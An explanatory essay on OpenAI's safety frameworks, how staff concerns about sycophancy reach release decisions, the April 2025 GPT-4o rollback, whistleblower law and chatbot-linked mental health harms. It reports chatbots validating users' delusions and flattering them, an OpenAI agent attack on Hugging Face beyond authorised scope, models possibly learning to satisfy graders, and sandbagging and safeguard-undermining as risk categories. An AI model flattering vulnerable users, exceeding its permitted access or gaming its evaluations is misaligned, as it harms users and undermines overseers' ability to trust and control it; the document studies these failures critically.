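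OpenAI could include tendencies if it wanted to, since two of its framework's research categories, on models that underperform in tests and models that undermine safeguards, refer to "propensity" as well as ability. Both tendencies matter because they could defeat the company's protections against the risks it tracks.

Relying on ability can also go wrong for risks that OpenAI already tracks. The company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. If a company estimates a model's abilities to decide how closely to monitor it, the company will monitor too little whenever the estimate is too low.

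### Which updates the framework covers

Developers change their chatbots often, and many of the changes are to manner and not to ability. OpenAI applies its framework to a new or updated deployment if there is a plausible chance that it will reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. Besides new frontier models and small updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, its examples include:
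- any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks by itself, that substantially extends what such systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or adding major features, if this makes the existing reports out of date

Suppose OpenAI retrains a chatbot to sound warmer without making it better at biology, hacking or AI research. None of the cases above clearly applies, even if the new tone affects users a great deal. The same is true if the company only rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation.

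The rule about major features is unlikely to help the psychologist, because it applies only when a feature makes the existing reports on capabilities or safeguards out of date, and those reports deal with the Tracked Categories. A memory that lets a chatbot recall months of conversation is a major feature and could well make users more attached to the product, but that attachment falls outside the Tracked Categories. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so it has some room to interpret the rule, though hardly enough to bring in a harm that the framework doesn't track.

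OpenAI limits its tests in this way for a practical reason. It releases models more often than it used to, and it would gain little from repeating a full set of biological tests each time it adjusted a chatbot's tone. However, a company that changes the tone on purpose could run a much smaller test of the behaviour it meant to change. The rule for small updates is also difficult to apply, because nobody can know whether a gain in capability is unexpectedly large without some testing.

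Under the slightly broader Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, it will also revise its published safety report if, for example, a serious incident materially undermines its grounds for accepting the risks. These rules could draw attention to a change in a model's personality, but they apply only to the risks the framework covers, and the lighter tests are optional.

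So adding sycophancy to the Tracked Categories would achieve little by itself. OpenAI would also have to test how its models behave in ordinary conversations, and test again whenever it changed the style of their responses.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, which gave it an opportunity to reconsider all this. According to Constantin, the company said that most of the text dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced changes in practice at the same time. The company was strengthening its monitoring, introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development, and tightening the safeguards for post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a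 model's skills and behaviour. It was also devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act.

OpenAI said it was raising its standards generally, not only responding to the Hugging Face breach. But these measures mainly address models that hackers could use to do harm or that act without permission, and none of them changes which risks qualify for tracking.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by the end of November 2026. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It described that threshold in much the same terms as in 2025 and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's 18 November post on managing frontier risk covers containing, testing and monitoring models from research to release. The five criteria and three Tracked Categories therefore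 seem to have stayed in force for at least 19 months. OpenAI has promised to review the framework at least once a year, but a review need not produce a new version.

The company's latest proposal gives even more weight to ability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI suggests that developers agree on shared capability thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would have to meet criteria focused on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI is proposing standards for the whole industry, and its own new framework may look different. But two models with the same perplexity can respond to a lonely user very differently, so these thresholds alone would not reveal the problem the psychologist has found.

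## What powers a framework gives to safety staff

OpenAI does not track sycophancy, so the psychologist cannot rely on the Preparedness Framework to hold back next week's release. She may have standing all the same, because a company can give its staff power over a problem in other ways. Standing has six parts, and an employee can have some without the rest:

1. An assigned owner: the problem is part of someone's job.
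2. A required measurement: the company has to test for the problem even if nobody asks.
3. A launch-blocking rule: a bad result stops the release until the company resolves it.
4. A route to leadership and the board: the finding reaches people who can act on it.
5. Access to the record: staff can see what the tests found and what reviewers recommended.
6. Protection from retaliation: raising the problem does not cost the employee her job.

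If a problem has an owner but no required test, whether it gets addressed depends a lot on how persuasive the owner is. Even with a required test, an alarming score may change nothing unless there is a rule that blocks the launch.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's research leader for biology and chemistry is responsible for the biologist's problem. OpenAI also lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework. Neither is clearly an executive responsible for risk across the whole company. Stelling and colleagues looked for such an officer in the twelve frameworks they scored, because in other hazardous industries such independent oversight helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. The median score on this criterion was zero. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Three companies earned partial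 credit for mentioning a related position, but OpenAI was not one of them.

Every model that the Preparedness Framework covers goes through automated tests before release, so the biologist doesn't have to ask for one. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews a Capabilities Report, which contains the results and any observations that should affect how they are interpreted. The group considers all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the biologist's own findings could count even if the scores stay below the preset levels. But with scores that low, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the threshold and recommend nothing further. She would then have to persuade it to order a deeper study.

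If the group decides that the model has reached High, it judges the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions. It is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. Since the release is only a week away, OpenAI could also ask the group to use a fast track meant for dangers that develop quickly.

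OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions leave much to OpenAI's judgement, but they require it to justify weakening its safeguards.

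OpenAI's Leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the group's recommendation, accept whatever risk remains, or decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". It also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The biologist's finding therefore goes to advisers appointed by the people they advise. Stelling and colleagues complain that most frameworks leave it unclear who has the last word or a veto. OpenAI's framework is clear on this, and it gives safety staff no veto.

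### Oversight and the record

The board of directors sits above Leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. Under the framework, only the board could stop a release against the CEO's wishes. However, a release does not need the committee's approval, and the framework gives employees no right to bring a case to the committee. If the committee relies on management for information, it may learn of a disagreement only after the model is released.

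The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, oversee the risks that the Frontier Governance Framework covers there. This means a second board oversees the biologist's subject, but it adds little for the psychologist, whose problem the framework barely covers.

OpenAI gives its employees a modest right to information. It promises to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, although OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive details. Colleagues may therefore find out if an executive overrules the group, which makes it harder to do so casually. But the summary need not explain why the executive disagreed, and OpenAI may redact the reasons it publishes for a major release.

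The psychologist can ask for the same summary, which will cover what the testers found about biology, hacking and AI research. It won't show whether anyone has studied how the model treats deluded users.

### Reporting a breach

If OpenAI skipped the biological tests to meet its release date, any employee could report this through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which the Preparedness Framework designates for concerns about "potential violations of this policy, or about its implementation". OpenAI promises to track such reports, investigate them appropriately and take corrective action if they prove true.

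OpenAI's framework does not require the company to test whether a model encourages delusions, so skipping that test would not break the framework's rules. The psychologist might still be able to use the Raising Concerns Policy, which, judging by its name, has a broader purpose. But she could not invoke OpenAI's promise in the framework to investigate, and whoever received her report would first have to decide whether the company had done anything wrong.

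A precise rule makes even a small breach visible. In its 2024 review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It considered the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. Without a set deadline, outsiders could not argue about whether the company loosened the rule too readily.

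Anthropic has a separate policy, with "Anti-Retaliation" in its title, for reporting breaches of its framework. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) found that staff could report anonymously through an outside service, NAVEX. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but AIWI thinks research partners and organisations that evaluate its models can probably use it too. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated version with more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation. The informal route could help someone who has seen only part of what happened and doesn't want to accuse colleagues of breaking a rule.

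Anthropic's policy would help the psychologist little more than OpenAI's does. AIWI emphasises that the policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct, including other violations of law, to policies that Anthropic had not published. An employee who discovered that a model was feeding users' delusions would have to rely on those other policies.

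Anthropic has also strengthened outside oversight of its framework. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports. The trust also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers could help staff if management ignored their warnings about catastrophic risk, but are unlikely to help with harms that the Risk Reports don't cover.

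### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Preparedness Framework does not itself promise to protect employees from retaliation. Retaliation became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they accused OpenAI of using pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property.

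OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found more than they described in their public letter. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

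The former employees addressed their letter to the board, its Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. They asked OpenAI to keep working with independent researchers and warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations, and in November it signed its agreements with four outside evaluators. The agreements are some evidence against the fear that OpenAI would abandon outside scrutiny, but they don't show why the three lost their jobs.

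The case shows how hard it is to enforce a ban on retaliation when an employer gives another reason for a dismissal. Confidentiality rules may be a particular problem for the psychologist. The biologist can take her evidence to an internal group that expects it, but if the psychologist's company has no test for the harm she has found, she may need help from clinicians or academics to design one, and they will want to see conversations that the company considers sensitive.

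### Who has to make the case

Here is how the two employees' positions compare in the week before the release.

| Part of standing | The biologist | The psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The research leader for biology and chemistry | Nobody whom OpenAI has publicly named |
| Measurement | OpenAI must test the model | Someone has to decide to test it |
| Launch-blocking rule | A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release | None in the framework |
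| Route upwards | A report to the Safety Advisory Group, then a recommendation to Leadership | Her manager, or any executive willing to listen |
| Record | A summary on request | Whatever she and her colleagues write down |
| Protection from retaliation | Company policy and the law | Company policy and the law, though the law may cover less |

Leadership can overrule or side with either woman, and nothing in the framework prevents a CEO from delaying a model that encourages delusions. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if its policy doesn't require it to. The psychologist is at a disadvantage when nobody acts, because her model is released on schedule unless she persuades someone to stop it. Once the biologist's model has reached High, it stays inside the company until someone decides that the safeguards are good enough.

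OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did the same with Astra in August 2026. Inconclusive evidence from the biologist therefore gives OpenAI a reason to be careful. If the psychologist's evidence is inconclusive, though, her colleagues can reply that she hasn't shown a problem, and they may be right.

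The psychologist also has more to decide before she can make her case. OpenAI decided long ago what score on a biological test should cause concern, but she has to choose a test, defend the choice, and say how often a model may agree with a delusion before the company should hold it back. If she proposes 5%, someone can ask why the limit shouldn't be 10%. She is unlikely to settle all this in a week while another team is preparing the launch.

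Employees at OpenAI have lost arguments of this kind. The company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, despite some testers' doubts. Some staff also wanted to alert the police about a user, but the company did not do so at the time.

Staff warnings can also fail on subjects that a framework tracks. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by e-mail that the company wasn't doing enough about security. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category, but the employees were objecting to how the company ran its tests, not presenting a test score that had crossed a threshold, so like the psychologist they had to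 persuade people.

Constantin reports that after the attack, OpenAI made monitoring mandatory during all reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. The monitoring software samples every token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. An employee who finds the monitoring switched off can now point to the rule and ask who approved the exception, instead of having to argue that monitoring is worthwhile.

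### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws can protect employees even where company policy does not, but the protection depends on what the employee reports. California's general law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. It forbids retaliation against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of law, whether to a public agency or to a person with authority over her. She doesn't have to prove that the company broke the law, but reporting a serious harm is not enough for protection if no law forbids that harm.

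SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI's designated framework under that law is the Frontier Governance Framework, in which the company promises not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. A biologist at OpenAI who reasonably believed the company was breaking this promise could argue that she was reporting a violation of state law. Her argument would be weaker if the company had broken only the Preparedness Framework, which is a voluntary policy, although the newer Frontier Governance Framework refers to it for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

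The psychologist would need to find another law. She might argue that the company was misleading consumers about its chatbot's safety. Staff who discovered sexualised chat with children could find an applicable law more easily, because statutes that protect children are more likely to apply. An employee's legal protection for reporting a harm that no framework covers may therefore depend on the harm.

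The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of law in fields that include consumer protection, product safety, public health and personal data. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The Act bans certain purposefully manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but a company whose chatbot flattered people into delusion could answer that it never intended this. European law may also do little to protect an employee in San Francisco.

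The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that senators introduced in May 2025, would do more for the psychologist. As introduced, it covers violations of federal law and also a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public health, public safety or national security. She could report such a danger without identifying a law the company had broken, though she might have trouble showing that the danger was substantial before anyone had measured it. The bill would protect her job if she reported it, but it would not require OpenAI to run her test or postpone the release.

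## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 some of OpenAI's own testers, much like the psychologist, felt that something was wrong but had no test score to prove it. Their concern was the way an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, talked to people. OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days. On 2 May the company published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains what happened and describes the company's review process in unusual detail.

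OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected examples users had reported. In one, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick". In another, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. These anecdotes don't show how common such replies were, but the second closely resembles what worries the psychologist.

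### How the flattery got into the training

Since GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers first train the model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals may measure whether the answer is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec or appeals to users. The weight of each signal helps determine how the finished model behaves.

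The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

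An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model could give an honest or a flattering answer. The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.675. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes when the ratings pass one third of the total, so two small changes could each leave the honest answer ahead but together put the flattering one ahead. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial when tested separately.

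OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### What could stop the launch

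OpenAI's review of the update had several stages, and few of them could block a release.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | An estimate of how useful people would find the model |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who knew the Model Spec | A matter of judgement |
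| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, with some tests of answers about suicide or health | The malicious-use tests could block it |
| Hallucination and deception tests | False or misleading answers | Mostly tracked progress |
| Frontier-risk tests | Severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons | Applied only to potentially frontier models |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Evidence for or against release |

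These checks missed sycophancy. The Preparedness Framework doesn't track it, and the blocking tests mostly covered misuse by people with bad intentions. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but the deployment process didn't measure whether the model complied. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of that process.

The update did well in offline evaluations and users in the A/B test liked it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these subjective doubts but decided to launch it, and now says that this was the wrong decision. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who discussed OpenAI's account on his blog, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the testers.

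Later that year, the *New York Times* published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It describes how this version of the update, known inside the company as HH, was chosen over other candidates. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. People preferred HH's responses and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

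The A/B test was unlikely to expose the fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings, then took favourable ratings from other users as evidence that the update was good. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too, and choosing the best-liked of several candidates selects for flattery even more. The testers' doubts didn't depend on what users liked, so they deserved more weight than a few dissenting opinions normally get.

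Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the formal results left out that discussion. But if the people who approved the launch knew about the channel, they overruled a specific warning. OpenAI writes only that "we" decided, and in July 2025 Georgetown Law still listed who had authorised the release as an open question.

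On either account, ChatGPT's tone was part of the testers' job, and their doubts reached the people who made the decision. But no rule allowed such doubts to hold the update back, so the testers had to persuade those people to delay it even though all the figures favored release.

It doesn't follow that OpenAI's framework caused the failure. The company had published the revised framework only nine days before the rollout began, so the revision can hardly explain the lack of a sycophancy test. OpenAI could have added one to its ordinary safety evaluations without changing the framework. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was already working on such tests, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The flattery was blatant enough that users complained right away, so even a simple comparison with the model's previous version might well have caught it.

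But a sycophancy test would not necessarily have stopped the launch. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception, and mostly used them to track its progress over time. If it had used a sycophancy score the same way, the testers would have had a number to support them, but OpenAI might still have overruled them because users liked the update.

### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

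OpenAI withdrew the faulty update from hundreds of millions of people in less than a week, which gives some support to the view that companies can correct gradual harms as they appear. But it could act so quickly because the fault was obvious and its most vocal users were mocking it in public.

The version that OpenAI restored seems to have been sycophantic too, though less so. OpenAI described it as "more balanced". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was an update from late March, known internally as GG, and that CEO Sam Altman was referring to both GG and HH when he complained that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to them, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI also adjusted GG's system prompt, although it later acknowledged that such changes affect a model's answers less than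 retraining does.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it. The company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress. The blatant flattery had lasted for days, but the milder kind continued for months because OpenAI did not replace GG as the default until August.

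### The promise to block launches

After the rollback, OpenAI's main commitment was to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do so even if it could measure a problem only indirectly or had only qualitative evidence, and even if the A/B results looked good. OpenAI admitted that its reviews of general behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its reviews of the risks it tracked.

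If OpenAI had made this promise a month earlier, the testers could have invoked it. The psychologist can invoke it too, since it means she doesn't have to put a number on her concern before anyone takes it seriously. But OpenAI did not say how strong a doubt has to be, who judges it, or what an employee can do if her manager dismisses it. And because the company made the promise in a blog post, the framework's procedure for reporting violations doesn't cover it.

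OpenAI made other changes that outsiders can check more easily, such as announcing even subtle updates and listing their known limitations. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let interested users try a model before launch. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

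### Sycophancy in later models

The first published sycophancy scores came in August 2025 with OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This time OpenAI had scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training to discourage it. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower "thinking" version scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

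These are large improvements, but they are OpenAI's own measurements. The company does not explain what a user would notice at a score of 0.145, or whether it graded the final test in the same way as the training. If it used the same grading for both, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader.

Independent researchers also found an improvement, though a less reassuring one. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), they held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5 about delusional and conspiratorial ideas, and had two research assistants and GPT-5 itself grade them. GPT-5 flattered less than GPT-4o and pushed back more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The paper also reports that in ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, GPT-5 was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. The conversations were meant to be difficult, so the rate in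 everyday use is presumably lower.

Other companies have this problem too. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) tested five models by having them continue the same escalating delusional conversation. It placed GPT-4o in the high-risk group, along with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both released long after OpenAI's rollback.

In October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that unsatisfactory responses had fallen by 65 to 80%. It also added tests to its standard pre-release safety review for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore now tests for the psychologist's problem, although it does so by choice.

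### Releases that went ahead

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that the model did slightly worse than its October predecessor on the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* gives the reliance scores as 0.986 for the older model and 0.945 for the new one, which means that the failure rate on these deliberately difficult conversations almost quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%.

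OpenAI had reasons to go ahead. GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August version on both mental health and emotional reliance. Early trials with real users suggested a slight improvement on mental health and worse performance on emotional reliance, though the latter result had low statistical confidence, and the company said it was investigating further. A promise to treat behaviour as launch-blocking can't sensibly mean that every lower score stops a release, because a developer could then hardly release anything.

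OpenAI handled uncertainty about emotional reliance differently from uncertainty about biological risk. It had released the thinking version of GPT-5 with the safeguards for High biological capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. With GPT-5.1 Instant, it had some evidence that users might become more dependent, and it released the model while it looked for more evidence. Neither concern delayed a release, but OpenAI had safeguards ready for biological risk, while for emotional reliance it promised to update its safeguards "where needed".

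OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to make ChatGPT warmer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI has since said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1. This doesn't prove that the pressure caused the lower scores or the decision to accept them, but users' preference for warmth, which had misled the company in April, was again influencing the design.

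OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026, when it let trials with real users outweigh a worse test result. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol kept to OpenAI's policies in 90.1% of its messages, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) acknowledges that this decline was statistically significant. OpenAI still released the model because the user trials had shown no increase in undesirable responses. These trials were better evidence than the A/B test of April 2025, since OpenAI used them to look for harmful responses and not only to learn what people enjoyed. However, such responses are rare, and OpenAI had warned in the case of GPT-5.1 that small trials measure them imprecisely.

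Neither the GPT-5.1 addendum nor the system card for the August update to GPT-5.6 gives a score for sycophancy, though OpenAI may still measure it internally. The published mental health tests are only a partial substitute because they check whether a response breaks OpenAI's policies, and a chatbot can call a hopeless business plan brilliant without breaking a safety policy. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, pointed out the same limitation for an earlier model.

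OpenAI has not publicly identified any release that it held back because a model was too agreeable. It may have rejected such versions before anyone outside heard of them, so its promise could be working without much public evidence. The clearest new rule for blocking models over their behaviour responds to a different problem, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that, after the attack, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely inside the company. Astra's tests examine, among other things, whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope.

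### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Some had grown attached to the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several other old models. It said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help people had valued in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It did not mention safety as a reason, though by then it was facing lawsuits over people who had come to harm after long conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o remained available to outside developers for use in their own products.

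## Emotional dependence, self-harm and threats of violence in chatbot conversations

Many of the people in those lawsuits had talked to ChatGPT for weeks or months. To find out whether a chatbot helped push a teenager towards suicide, someone may have to read thousands of messages, most of which look harmless on their own. The flattery of April 2025 was easier to spot, because it appeared in so many replies that users noticed it within days.

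The known cases are few compared with the number of users. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. An *Observer* investigation, which also appears as Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), identified at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases involving chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. The Human Line, a support group, had collected another 376 cases from people who came forward. These counts depend on who contacted a lawyer, a journalist or a support group, so the true number could be much higher. They may also include people who would have fallen ill without a chatbot.

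### Why tests of single answers miss the harm

A chatbot's replies can gradually change someone's beliefs, mood or habits for the worse over a conversation, even if a reviewer would accept each reply on its own. One such harm is emotional dependence, in which a person comes to rely on the chatbot for comfort and withdraws from other people. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) adds compulsive use and disrupted sleep, and points out that people can deteriorate even if the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe.

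One man's last conversation with ChatGPT shows that a safety test's result can depend on which replies it grades. Taylor, a 25-year-old with earlier diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, came to believe that he had found a conscious being inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. On 25 April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. Police shot him dead the same day. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT at first seemed to encourage his anger, but its safety filters eventually took effect and it urged him to seek help. A test that graded only the later replies might well have passed the model.

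Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. Suppose each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. The model would pass 99.9% of single-answer tests, but someone who received 3,000 replies would have a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply. The heaviest users therefore face the most risk, and some of them talk to the model so much because they are already unwell.

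A model's replies depend on the earlier messages in the conversation, so the failures aren't random. If one reply accepts that the user's neighbours are spying on him, the next is likely to build on that. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, and Morrin cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models did worse over several turns than in one. A chatbot with memory can also carry the delusion into the next day's conversation.

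A chatbot may also harm a user without giving any dangerous reply. If a lonely user cancels dinner with a friend to keep talking, the chatbot might say that it is enjoying the conversation and ask what he would like to discuss next. That reply is friendly, but if he cancels plans like this every evening for three months, he may lose his friends.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) distinguishes several levels at which a company can look for risk: a single reply, a conversation, a series of sessions, an entire account, and information from outside the chatbot. All the companies it discusses at least filter single messages, but long conversations are a known difficulty across the industry.

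### Studies of long conversations

Allan Brooks, aged 47, spent more than 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT, convinced that he had discovered a mathematical principle that could disrupt the internet. *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and it assured him that it was. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, examined a sample of 200 messages from the case. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

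Adler chose a conversation that had gone badly wrong, so his figures don't show how often this happens. They do suggest that software could have detected the problem by looking at many messages together, because a chatbot agreeing with nearly everything a man writes for three weeks is much more worrying than a single agreeable reply. Adler recommends that OpenAI scan its products for users at risk in this way.

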